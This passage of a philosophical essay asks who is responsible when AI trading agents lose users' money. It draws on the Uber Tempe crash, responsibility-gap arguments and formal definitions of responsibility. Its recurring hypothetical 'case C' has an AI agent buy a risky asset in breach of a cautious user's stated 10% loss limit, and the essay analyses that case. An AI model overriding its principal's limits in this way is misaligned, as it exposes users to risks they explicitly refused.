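$$\text{expected losers} = 1{,}000 \times 0.4 = 400$$

$$\text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{1{,}000 \times 0.4 \times 0.6} \approx 15$$

About two-thirds of the time, between 385 and 415 users will lose. If 400 lose, the group gains $2.4 million and loses $1.2 million, for a profit of $1.2 million. If the agents all took S instead, the expected profit would be $235,000. The group would do worse than that with R only if at least 538 users lost, which is practically impossible if the bets are independent.

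It doesn't follow that the developer should give everyone R. A risk-averse user gets $7,000 or $14,000, never the average, and the winners don't share their gains with her. As Thoma points out, imposing a risk-neutral design doesn't change the possible outcomes or the odds of any single choice, so she has no reason to agree to it.

The calculation does show that a developer launching R for 1,000 users can't call the losses a surprise, because it knows that about 400 of them will each lose $3,000. That knowledge alone doesn't make it blameworthy. A ski manufacturer can predict roughly how many of its customers will break a leg, but if the skis are sound and the customers know the risk, it hasn't wronged them. A developer that has disclosed the odds to 1,000 bold users in case A can offer a similar defense.

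The same kind of forecast is much more damaging to the developer when the users are cautious. At the 2% breach rate, each cautious user has a 0.8% chance of losing $3,000 on a trade. If 1,000 of them make one trade each, the developer should expect about eight losses of $3,000, give or take three, from risks the users had refused. If it knows this and keeps quiet, it has exposed all of them to a risk they refused, knowing roughly how many will lose money.

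These forecasts assume independence, which fails when agents buy similar assets. If all 1,000 agents effectively make one shared bet, there is a 40% chance that every user loses and a 60% chance that nobody does. The expected number of losers is still 400, but that number will never occur. Even a mild correlation matters. If the correlation between any two agents' results is *ρ*, then

$$\text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{1{,}000 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 \times (1 + 999\rho)}$$

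With a correlation of *ρ* = 0.1, the standard deviation rises from about 15 to about 156. Thoma's case for risk neutrality is then much weaker, because the total is no longer close to certain. If all users share a single bet, a developer who gives everyone R has a 40% chance of costing them $3 million in total.

Correlation makes the number of losers harder to predict, but it is also another risk the developer can look for. No user can see from her own account that thousands of other agents hold the same position. The developer may be able to see this, and its design may be why they all hold it. If the agents also sell at the same time, they may push the price down and make R worse than each agent estimated. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite sudden crashes in markets dominated by high-speed automated trading as a precedent.

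Thoma thinks the gap between the two perspectives makes it hard to share responsibility between designers and users. If the company makes every agent risk-neutral because that is better in the aggregate, it seems unfair to hold a cautious user responsible when her agent chooses R, which she would have rejected. If the company instead builds agents that faithfully copy their cautious users, it seems unfair to blame the company for those users' lower earnings as a group.

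This is a good objection to making both parties responsible for the same decision about how much risk to take, but it is less of a problem if they answer for different things. In case A, the user answers for the tolerance she stated, and the developer answers for the agent's estimates and for telling her the odds. Thoma also allows that an agent can act on a user's behalf while its designers remain mostly responsible, for instance when they guess her values and give her no control over the settings.

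### When supervision is set up to fail

Developers often respond to the problem of responsibility by putting a human in charge of checking the system. Uber did this with its self-driving test cars. On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of them struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the road was dry and lit, and the automated system was driving with a human operator in the driver's seat.

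The software detected something ahead 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle and back. KPBS (2019) reported from the investigation that the software never recognized Herzberg as a jaywalking pedestrian and that its braking was not designed to avoid an imminent collision. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, which would probably have prevented the crash. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, enough time to travel about 11 feet at its speed of 39 mph.

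The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was not watching the road. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the NTSB's finding that she was looking away for an extended period, towards where she had put her cell phone. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video. Vasquez disputes this, according to Clatterbuck and colleagues. She says she was only listening to a show on her own phone, and was looking at her work phone to monitor a company message channel. Uber says she was supposed to monitor the channel only when she wasn't driving.

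The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, but it also described her behavior as typical of "automation complacency", the loss of attention that comes from supervising a system that usually works. She had completed the route more than 70 times. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut safety drivers to one per car, according to Fortune. A second person could have watched the road while the first dealt with messages. The unit running the tests also had no standalone safety division.

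Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Prosecutors accused her of negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to a lesser crime. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn against reading much into the plea, since it spared her prison. They argue that Uber should have known that people in her position stop paying attention, and should have made sure she knew the automatic braking was off, though they don't claim that she did nothing wrong.

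Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, used the crash as an example before Vasquez was charged. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system she had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish finds the same pattern in aviation. Research shows that people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. But under the certification rules she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so only the pilot seems to have failed if the handover goes wrong.

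This doesn't happen in every accident. In the 1980s, a software error in a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses. The technicians could tell that the machine had malfunctioned only when patients reported pain, and fault had been assigned to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public. Operators seem most likely to be blamed unfairly when they had some chance to intervene, even a poor one.

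An AI agent that asks for approval gives its user such a chance. Suppose that, after 70 sensible trades, it proposes R to the cautious user in a message that leaves out the possible loss and gives her ten seconds to respond. If she taps "approve", the developer has a record of her consent. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that last-second approval is not a genuine endorsement unless the user has access to the relevant details and enough attention to consider them. Suppose instead that the agent clearly warns her that R could lose 30%, three times her limit, and gives her an hour to decide. She also has more freedom than Vasquez, who was doing a job on her employer's terms, and it's her own money at risk. If she approves the trade after that warning, she can't blame the loss on the design.

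### Whether developers have enough control

The main objection to this view is that developers cannot control or predict what an autonomous agent will do, so holding them responsible would be unfair. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made this argument about the programmers of autonomous weapons, as part of a case that nobody may be responsible for what such weapons do. It seems to apply to trading agents too, since no one at the company chose R and the engineers may be unable to explain why the agent did.

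Nyholm replies that unpredictability alone is not an excuse. Someone who uses a machine she knows is dangerous can't predict what it will do if it runs on a randomizing algorithm, but she is responsible for the harm because she chose to use it. The lack of control would matter only if the machine were an agent acting independently of the people around it. Nyholm thinks cars and military robots are not like this, since people set their goals and can stop or update them.

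The reply works well for failures that the developer has measured. The developer can predict about 20 breaches in every 1,000 trades, though not which cautious user's agent will take R on a given day. It can also decide whether to release an agent with that record. Controlling the release is enough to make it answerable for the breaches, even though it can't control any particular one.

The objection is stronger when a failure is of a kind nobody has seen before. Suppose the agent respects loss limits in every test but misreads a new type of contract, on which users can lose more than they invested. The developer had no breach rate to disclose. Whether it was negligent depends on whether a careful developer would have tested that contract or kept the agent away from it. Nyholm also accepts that real responsibility gaps could arise if people completely lost control of a system and could neither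 stop nor change it.

A company may have no way of foreseeing its trading agent's first loss on a new contract. But if the company learns of that loss on Monday and could suspend the agent but leaves it running unchanged, it can't give the same excuse for the losses on Tuesday.

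## The view that the AI system itself can be to blame

If a human broker had agreed to the cautious user's 10% limit and then bought R, she would blame the broker first and the broker's employer second. In case C, an AI agent bought R even though its instructions included her limit, so perhaps she should blame the agent.

An agent's capacities determine whether it can be answerable or accountable for a loss, and not just one of its causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers agree that current computers can't be morally responsible, but not all of them think this will always be true. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought a computer could be responsible if it had beliefs about its own beliefs and desires, and gave HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as an example.

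### Whether the agent knew the limit and acted freely

Being able to repeat the limit, as the coding agent at PocketOS could, is weak evidence that the agent took it into account when it chose. A better test would offer the agent R and S many times under different limits. If it nearly always takes S under a 10% limit and R under a 40% limit, it knows the limit in a practical sense. An agent that breaks the limit in 2% of trades would pass this test, so its breach in case C looks more like a lapse than ignorance.

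Freedom is harder to assess. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, treats an AI system as having control over any action that results from the correct operation of its program. The developer in case C might reply that a breach is by definition incorrect operation. That does not seem to follow, since the software may have run exactly as usual and still selected R. The case would be different if the agent had selected S and a fault in the broker's system had turned the order into R.

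Other philosophers require more than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot's autonomy is undermined because its capacities come from engineering and programming. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, they doubt that a machine would be fit to be held responsible even if it had the relevant knowledge and control. People don't choose their genes or upbringing either, so having been shaped by others can't be the whole problem. The argument is more convincing if the developer chose the goal that led the agent to R and could quickly replace it.

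### Beckers's definition of responsibility

Beckers defines responsibility for an outcome precisely enough for a computer to apply. Taking control for granted, the definition sets two conditions.

The causal condition builds on an older idea, that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. An action directly causes an outcome if it belongs to a set of actual facts that together guarantee the outcome, and the rest of the set would not guarantee it without the action. An action can also cause an outcome through a chain of such steps. Beckers adds that the agent must have had an alternative that would not have caused the outcome along the same chain or any part of it. Without this requirement, an assassin's failure to shoot can count as a cause of the victim's death when a second assassin kills him instead.

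An agent meets the epistemic condition if, by the probabilities it assigned before acting, some alternative would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left it equally likely but made the agent less likely to be its cause. The second possibility covers cases like a firing squad of ten in which each member is certain that the others will shoot. No single shot changes the probability of death, but each member could have avoided causing it.

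Now let *L* be the loss of $3,000 in case C. It occurs if the agent takes R and R pays the lower amount. Those two facts guarantee the loss, and the bad result for R would have cost the user nothing if the agent hadn't bought it. If the agent had taken S, there would have been no such loss for it to cause. So the agent's choice meets the causal condition. If the agent estimated the odds correctly, it meets the epistemic condition too:

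$$\Pr(L \mid R) = 0.4 > \Pr(L \mid S) = 0$$

Beckers measures the degree of responsibility by comparing the chosen action with the one that makes the outcome least likely, which here is S. The degree is the increase in the probability of the outcome, plus the increase in the probability of causing it, multiplied by a weight *α*. If the second increase is negative, it counts as zero. R causes the loss whenever the loss occurs, so both increases are 0.4.

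$$d = (0.4 - 0) + \alpha\,(0.4 - 0) = 0.4\,(1 + \alpha)$$

The result for case A is the same, because the agent had the same options and odds, and the calculation doesn't include the user's instruction.

The instruction does matter when we apply the definition to the user. In case A, her bold instruction led to R, and a cautious one would have led to S. If she knew the odds and expected the agent to obey, her degree of responsibility for the loss is also 0.4(1 + *α*). In case C, the user gave the instruction that made the loss least likely, so she fails the epistemic condition and her instruction doesn't make her responsible. She might still be responsible for using the agent. If she knew about the 0.8% chance of losing $3,000 through a breach, and would otherwise have kept the money in cash, that decision makes her responsible to degree 0.008(1 + *α*).

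To find a difference between the agent's conduct in A and in C, we have to change the outcome. Let *B* be the breach itself, meaning that the agent exposes the user to a loss she has ruled out. In case C, R makes the breach certain and S makes it impossible, so the agent's degree of responsibility for the breach is

$$d = (1 - 0) + \alpha\,(1 - 0) = 1 + \alpha$$

In case A, no breach occurs, so there is nothing to be responsible for. The agent's degree of responsibility for the breach is the same in both versions of case C, although the lucky version involves no loss.

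The definition doesn't specify whether we should care more about the loss or the breach. Beckers intends responsibility to come before blame, and a judgment of blame would also have to consider how good or bad the outcome was and what would have had to be given up to avoid it. An agent with a high score may therefore have done nothing blameworthy, as in case A, where it followed a reasonable instruction.

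The definition also seems too lenient on careless agents. Because it uses the agent's own probabilities, an agent that wrongly puts the chance of the loss at 5% has a degree of only 0.05(1 + *α*), and one that puts it at zero isn't responsible. The definition can't be right as an account of negligence, because it would also clear a developer of responsibility for the breach if they never tested whether the agent respects limits but sincerely believed that it always would.

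### Whether the agent can act wrongly

Many philosophers would say that an agent can pass all of Beckers's tests and still lack what matters most, a grasp of moral reasons. Semler's Oxford doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), develops this objection by distinguishing "deontic" moral agents, which can do wrong, from "responsible" moral agents, which can also be accountable for it. For example, an older child who punches a classmate does something wrong, even if she is too young to bear full responsibility.

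Semler holds that an agent can do wrong only if it has moral concepts and can act intentionally, which requires mental states such as beliefs and desires. To be accountable, it must also respond to moral reasons and understand why they matter. Semler doesn't list consciousness as a condition for either. Semler thinks an AI system could in principle meet all these conditions, but that existing systems don't even have mental states.

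One argument that an AI system can be to blame starts from Dennett's view that something has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it is a good way to explain and predict its behavior. Semler argues that attributing beliefs and desires to chatbots is not a good way to explain them, because small changes of wording can reverse what they appear to believe. Semler also describes a comparison from Murray Shanahan and colleagues between a person and a chatbot playing twenty questions. The person picks an object at the start, but the chatbot can answer all the questions without having picked one. If the player has it generate its final answer again, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers.

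This evidence comes from systems available by 2024 and may not apply to trading agents. An agent that writes down a plan and follows it for several days has something more like a settled intention. "It prefers safe stocks" would have been a useful guide to what Jake Nesler's agent would do next, at least before he tuned it. The agent was only predicting text, but that doesn't rule out its having preferences. Semler accepts that a person can have beliefs even though we could also describe her brain as firing neurons.

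Semler's argument about moral reasons is harder to answer. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, so that they give the kinds of answers raters prefer. If the raters had preferred sexist answers, the chatbots would give those instead. Semler concludes that a chatbot can at best act in accordance with moral reasons, but never acts for those reasons. Similarly, an agent might respect loss limits only because its training rewarded doing so, and would ignore them if the training had rewarded higher returns.

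A human broker with different parents or a different employer might ignore limits too. But we can ask the broker what is wrong with gambling a client's apartment deposit, and we expect the answer to carry over to cases the broker has never met. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an argument that a machine can't justify itself in this way, because when asked why it did something, it can at best list the causes. Today's language models easily produce text that reads like a justification, but it is hard to show that the reasons in the text influenced the choice, and that the agent would act on them where nobody had trained it to. Until someone shows both, there is little basis for calling the agent answerable, let alone accountable.

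If Semler is right about mental states, the agent in case C didn't even do wrong when it bought R. It malfunctioned, as a clock does when it shows the wrong time. In one of Semler's examples, a giraffe takes a bank's money, and only the manager who put it in charge of security does wrong.

### Holding a machine responsible

Semler asks what an agent must be like before it can be responsible. Tigard's *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021) starts instead from what people do when they hold someone responsible. Tigard draws on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, whose 1962 essay made attitudes such as resentment and gratitude central to moral responsibility. In a follow-up article, Tigard contrasts the view that objective facts about someone make them responsible with the view that other people's reactions to them do.

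Tigard proposes that we can direct some of our responsibility practices, including forms of sanction, at machines without first showing that they are moral agents like us. He accepts that this falls short of the full responsibility we ascribe to people. He also notes that sanctions would be less likely to work on a system more intelligent than humans.

One problem with starting from our reactions is that they can be misplaced. People get angry at printers, for example, but printers aren't responsible for paper jams. We need a standard for which reactions are fitting, and it will probably refer to what the target can understand or do in response, which would bring back many of Semler's conditions.

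Critics also doubt that holding a machine responsible achieves anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Sparrow and Peter Asaro object that computers can't be punished because they can't suffer. But people who blame someone don't always want them to suffer. The cautious user may just want an admission that the agent ignored her limit, an apology and her $3,000 back. The agent can generate an apology, but if it feels no regret, the apology gives her little reason for comfort. The agent also has no money, so any refund has to come from a person or a company. Tigard points out that we fine corporations even though they are unlikely to respond as a person would. But a corporation has assets to pay the fine and managers with a reason to avoid another.

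A more practical reply is that we can correct, restrict or withdraw a system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders compare artificial agents to dogs, which we correct or punish without thinking them morally responsible. They propose treating artificial agents as accountable, in a thinner sense than Shoemaker's, and modifying or deleting those that behave badly.

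Retraining or withdrawing the agent can serve some of the purposes of blame. If retraining cuts the agent's breach rate from 2% to 0.5%, then among 1,000 cautious users who each make one trade, the expected number who lose $3,000 through a breach falls from eight to two. By withdrawing the agent, the developer would also show users that it takes their limits seriously. But a carmaker achieves much the same by recalling faulty brakes, without anyone blaming the brakes. Someone also has to choose the right target for the correction, because if the developer deletes only the copy that bought R, the same model is still trading in the other 999 accounts.

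### Whether blaming the agent shields people

Deborah Johnson, a critic of Floridi and Sanders, worries that treating computers as independent moral agents draws attention away from the people who build and use them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks a computer's behavior remains connected to the intentions of its designers and users. An article on AIhub goes further, arguing that describing a system's ability to work unsupervised as "moral agency" itself helps people deflect responsibility. Elish showed how the nearest human operator can end up with the blame. An AI agent would be even more convenient to blame, because it has no lawyer and no reputation outside the company that made it.

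Blaming the agent doesn't have to reduce anyone else's blame. Beckers's degrees are not shares of a fixed total, so in case A the agent's 0.4(1 + *α*) doesn't reduce the user's. The danger is how companies and the public use the idea. A developer could announce that it retired a "rogue" trading agent and then release a successor without testing whether it respects loss limits. Anyone satisfied by the retirement might never ask why the first agent went on sale with a 2% breach rate.

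The cautious user in case C can still want the agent withdrawn, and she can call that holding it responsible. But the agent can't withdraw itself from the market or refund her $3,000, so she has to take both demands to the developer.

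## The view that no one may be to blame, and what could fill the gap

Suppose the cautious user in case C complains to the developer and finds that it wasn't careless. It had run the agent through thousands of simulated trades without breaching a loss limit, and it had published the results. Then an exchange changed the format of its prices overnight. The agent read R's possible loss of 30% as 3%, which was within her 10% limit, and bought R. The user did nothing wrong, and the developer seems to have done nothing wrong either, so if it makes no sense to blame the agent, she may have nobody to blame.

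### The argument for a gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that cases in which no one may be to blame would become more common as machines learned from experience. An ordinary machine's manual describes what the machine will do, which gives the operator control. If she uses a candle in the normal way and burns down her house, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps changing its behavior after it leaves the factory.

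In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator that learns by trial and error leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which turns out to be expensive. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had adjusted its own settings to the building's traffic, so nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented the delay. The delay also wasn't a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

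Sparrow's 2007 argument about autonomous weapons is similar. Besides the programmers, he found reasons not to hold the commanding officer or the weapon itself responsible for a war crime that the weapon commits. Applied to AI agents in general, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
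2. Autonomous agents sometimes cause harm that nobody could have predicted or prevented in that instance.
3. So neither the people who made the agent nor the people who used it had enough control over that harm.
4. The agent is not the kind of thing that can be responsible.
5. There are no other candidates.
6. So nobody is responsible for the harm.

Matthias thinks we can't do without learning machines, so we will have to find a moral and legal way to deal with the gap. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons, since a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the killing.

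The second premise fits some agents better than others. If a developer freezes a language model before release, the model doesn't learn during use as the elevator does. It may still behave differently for each user, because it works from her instructions and from notes on earlier conversations. Matthias says the programmers of learning machines transfer part of their control to the machine's environment. For a personal agent, much of that environment is the user. Jake Nesler kept pushing his agent into riskier trades, so he had some of the control over those trades that Anthropic lacked.

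Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't yet show that there is a gap. Nobody is responsible for an earthquake, and we don't usually feel that somebody ought to be. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer proposed a definition in 2017 that allows for this, which Da Silva (2024) discusses in *Responsibility Gaps*. By their definition, there is a gap when it seems fitting to hold somebody to account for what happened to a certain degree, but either it isn't fitting to hold anybody to account, or it is fitting only to a lesser degree than the case seems to call for.

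The philosopher Philip Pettit gives the example of a ferry that capsized near the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify any individual whose fault was serious enough for the punishment that so many deaths seemed to demand. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, holds instead that several people were morally responsible and that the difficulty was working out who was responsible for what, which is a problem of evidence.

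The distinction between missing evidence and a responsibility gap matters when one company supplies a user's AI assistant and another carries out its orders. If one of them made a serious mistake and the records don't show which, the user lacks evidence. There is a responsibility gap only if complete records would still show too little fault to match the harm she suffered.

### Which losses could leave a gap

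Da Silva also describes a condition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, that a machine's action leaves a gap only if a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible for it. This is a useful test for blame in the four cases.

A human broker who told the bold user the odds and then bought R on her instruction would not be to blame for her $3,000 loss. So if an agent does the same in case A and nobody is to blame, there is no responsibility gap. Case B is similar. In case D, the bold user could reasonably criticize a broker who bought S against her wishes, but she still has her money, so any gap would probably be smaller. Case C is the most plausible candidate for a gap, because we would certainly blame a human broker who knew about the 10% limit and bought R anyway.

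But a human broker who misread a new price format in good faith might not be to blame either. If the agent's error was like that, the user has suffered a familiar kind of accident. A better example of a responsibility gap is an agent that reads the price correctly, has the limit in its instructions and still buys R, although its developer tested it thoroughly and never saw it do this.

In case A, the user and the developer could know that R had a 40% chance of losing $3,000 and decide beforehand whether that was acceptable, even though nobody could predict the loss itself, since R might have paid $14,000. If a malfunction is unforeseeable, the user can't accept or refuse the risk of it, and the developer can't disclose that risk.

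Matthias doesn't think statistical knowledge closes the gap. In his example, knowing that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance doesn't rule out errors. That seems too strict. A gambler knows only the odds when she places a bet, and we don't say she lacked the control to be responsible for losing it. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a machine without properly advertising its dangers. On his view, a developer that concealed a 2% breach rate would therefore be at fault for selling the agent, though not for the particular trade. The cautious user may not care much about that distinction if she would never have bought the agent had she known the breach rate.

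### Whether carelessness covers most cases

Köhler and colleagues argue that the familiar standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed responsibility gaps, according to *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference paper that reviews both sides of the dispute.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* reaches a similar conclusion by rejecting the first premise. It keeps the usual conditions of causation, free choice and knowledge, but denies that responsibility also requires control over events once they are under way. A driver with epilepsy can't control the car during a seizure. But if she knew she might have one and decided to drive anyway, she can be responsible for injuring a cyclist. Similarly, somebody who sends out an autonomous weapon doesn't know which mistakes it will make, but does know that it may kill civilians.

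Knowing about a risk does not by itself make someone responsible for the result. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) object to a similar view in *Responsibility Before Freedom*. They point out that a person who goes on vacation knows she might be mugged, but if she takes sensible precautions and it happens anyway, she isn't responsible for the mugging. Unlike the tourist, the driver exposed other people to a serious danger, perhaps without a good enough reason. So it also matters whether the risk was justified, which is already part of the ordinary idea of recklessness.

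That leaves the developer who takes a justified risk. Suppose it has cut the breach rate to 1 in 10,000, tells users so and can't reduce it further at a reasonable cost. If each breach means taking R, and 100,000 cautious users make one trade each, the expected number who lose $3,000 is

$$100{,}000 \times 0.0001 \times 0.4 = 4$$

The developer has been neither negligent nor reckless towards these four people. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp would treat their losses as accidents, provided that society should tolerate the remaining risk. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke reply that an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than her colleagues is no less to blame when she does commit a wrong. But this assumes that she did commit a wrong. If she had made a mistake despite taking great care, her good record would be a reason to think that she wasn't careless this time either.

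*In the loop, out of sync* also summarizes a more general reply from defenders of the gap. They argue that today's learning systems are not deterministic, so their outputs are impossible in principle to predict, and that it is unjust to blame anyone for unpredictable outputs unless the systems operate under suitable constraints.

How much this proves depends on how precisely we describe the failure. Nobody could have predicted that the agent would read 30% as 3% that morning, but an engineer could have predicted that an exchange would someday change its format and that the agent might misread it. The broader the description, the easier it is to say that the developer should have foreseen the failure. If it is too broad, every failure becomes foreseeable, because every developer knows that an agent might somehow lose money.

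A description of the risk is fair if the developer could have worked out from it what to do. "The agent might misread a price" is fair, because the developer could have made the agent stop trading whenever a figure looked very different from the day before. If checks like this are well known and easy to add, the developer at the start of this section was negligent after all, however many trades it had simulated. "Something might go wrong" is not a fair description, because the only precaution it suggests is keeping the agent off the market.

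The reply also makes an exception for systems under suitable constraints, and this exception is a large one for loss limits. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, whose account the conference paper uses, think that people have meaningful control over a system if two conditions hold. The system's behavior must respond to the reasons that the relevant people consider decisive, and it must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can and can't do. A check outside the model that blocks any order above the cautious user's limit would do much to meet the first condition, even if nobody could predict which orders the model would propose. The check would not have caught the misread price if it relied on the same figure, so the developer would also need to check the price independently.

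### Whether a gap would matter

Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but doubt that we should always close them. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some are welcome because they relieve people of tragic choices. A choice is tragic in this sense when moral obligations conflict and the person must sacrifice one, which leaves her with a moral stain whatever she does. One example is a doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 50 and 80.

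Danaher describes three ways of coping with a tragic choice. People can convince themselves that it isn't really tragic, delegate it to somebody else, or make it and live with the consequences. All three have drawbacks. Delegating to a machine can reduce them, but then we have to accept that nobody may be fully responsible for what the machine decides. Danaher claims only that this trade-off is sometimes worthwhile.

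The choice between R and S does not seem tragic, because neither the bold user, who wants a higher return, nor the cautious user, who wants a safer one, has to betray anybody. The argument is more relevant to a woman who manages her family's savings and can pay for either her father's care or her brother's rehabilitation. She might be relieved to let an agent decide. But her brother may be unhappy to hear that nobody made the decision, and she still chose to hand it over. Her relief is also no reason to excuse a developer whose agent misreads prices.

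Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, asks what we would lose if nobody deserved blame. Philosophers have suggested many purposes for blaming people, such as deterring them, teaching them to notice moral reasons, demanding their respect and protesting against how they have treated us. Gogoshin thinks blame mainly aims to get people to behave responsibly, which reduces harm, and to take responsibility for what they do, but that it often serves these aims badly and does harm of its own. Gogoshin accepts that AI leaves responsibility gaps but denies that they are unique to AI or threaten anything we should care about. Gogoshin also argues that the people behind AI systems, and what they want from those systems, matter more than whether the systems are opaque. Matthias made a similar point in an interview with The Irish Times (2023), saying that closing the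 gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

This is persuasive about deterrence. If a company loses money or customers with each breach, it has a reason to prevent the next one, whether or not it deserves resentment. The cautious user can't protest to a price feed, but she loses nothing by this if everybody took proper care, because protest makes most sense as an objection to somebody's lack of regard for her. She would have something to protest about if the company then ignored her messages.

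*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* adds that we can show that a victim matters without finding someone to blame, as we do at a funeral. But neither a gesture of respect nor retraining the agent gets the user in case C her $3,000 back, which may be most of the problem for her.

### Answering for a loss without being at fault

Even if no one is to blame, somebody may still owe the user a response. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) accepts that perhaps no human is blameworthy for harm that an autonomous system causes, but argues that the computing professionals who designed the system must still take responsibility for the harm. Goetze calls this vicarious responsibility, meaning responsibility in some sense for what another agent does, and bases it on the special connection between the designers' own agency and the system they create.

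Goetze worries that professionals will otherwise accept praise for their systems while refusing to repair the harm. This worry is reasonable for trading agents, since a company that advertises its agent's best trades has little basis for disowning the worst ones. But not every connection to the harm is enough to create the duty. The exchange that changed its price format also contributed to the loss in the example, yet it would be odd to ask its engineers to take responsibility for the agent's trades. The developer's connection is closer because the developer shaped how the agent makes decisions.

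The duty also requires more than some accounts of taking responsibility do. Elinor Mason, whose view Gogoshin describes, thinks people can take responsibility for things they don't fully control, such as their own biases. But she doesn't consider this a moral duty, and she limits it to a person's own actions. On her view, a developer could take responsibility for releasing the agent, but hardly for the agent's decision to buy R.

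Strict moral answerability, which Baum and colleagues apply to AI agents, gives a more exact test. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), the philosopher Maximilian Kiener sets two conditions for it. The person must have caused the harm, and she must already have had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. Kiener's main example, from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The child's family may ask the driver to explain what happened, assure them that he took care and acknowledge his part, and he has to respond. His answer can be as short as "I did my best, but I failed, and that failure was beyond my control", though sometimes an apology is appropriate.

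Shoemaker would disagree, because he thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the driver's judgment was not at fault. Kiener argues against this by drawing on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason we fail to act on doesn't disappear but becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, make it up to them another way, or at least apologize. Dismissing the child's death as bad luck would be a further failure by the driver to respect the family, and answering them is part of the next best thing. Kiener claims only that strict answerability is the best explanation of what people owe each other in such cases, not that his argument is conclusive.

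Neither view requires much in case A, where the bold user asked for the risk. The table shows what each view would plausibly require, assuming the odds were stated honestly and the agent worked properly.

| View | Who | Explanation | Apology | Repair or compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious responsibility | User | To anyone who relies on the money | Perhaps to the same people | Help with their shortfall, if she can |
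| Vicarious responsibility | Developer | How the agent came to choose R | An acknowledgment of its part in the loss | Correcting any error it finds, but no refund |
| Strict moral answerability | User | To people whose money she had a duty to protect | Perhaps to the same people | None on this ground alone |
| Strict moral answerability | Developer | Whether the agent estimated the odds properly and kept to her limit | None if it did | None on this ground alone |

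The first row extends Goetze's view, which is about computing professionals, to users who direct their own agents. If the user lost only her own money, she has nobody else to answer to. The developer was obliged to guard against bad estimates and broken limits, not against R paying $7,000, so it isn't strictly answerable for the bad result itself. The developer should still be ready to explain the trade, because the user can't tell from a $3,000 loss whether she had bad luck in a fair gamble or the agent misjudged the odds.

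A refund would also change what the bold user bought. At R's odds, a developer that covered these losses would expect to pay $1,200 per trade. If it recovered this through fees, she would be paying for insurance she hadn't asked for.

On both views, the developer owes more in case C. It had an obligation to guard against breaches and its agent committed one, so it owes the cautious user an explanation and an apology even if it took every reasonable precaution. It is less clear whether it also owes her money. Kiener distinguishes strict answerability from strict liability, and allows people to avoid liability by showing that they took due care. But Gardner's principle seems to support more than an explanation. If the developer had a reason to keep her out of R, the next best thing might be to bring her up to the amount S would have left her with on average. That would cost it $3,235, the difference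 between S's expected value of $10,235 and the $7,000 she has left.

### Filling the gap or renaming it

One could object that these views rename the gap without filling it. The cautious user wanted to know who was to blame, but she gets only an explanation from a developer who isn't to blame.

A European Commission report on self-driving cars, which Danaher summarizes, distinguishes three things that may be missing after a harm: someone to give a public account of it, someone to blame for it and someone to pay for it. Strict answerability addresses the first of these. Kiener argues that AI brings an abundance of responsibility, because engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users may all have helped to cause a harm that they had a duty to guard against. The problem is then practical, because the user in case C could receive sincere explanations from five departments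 and still be $3,000 poorer.

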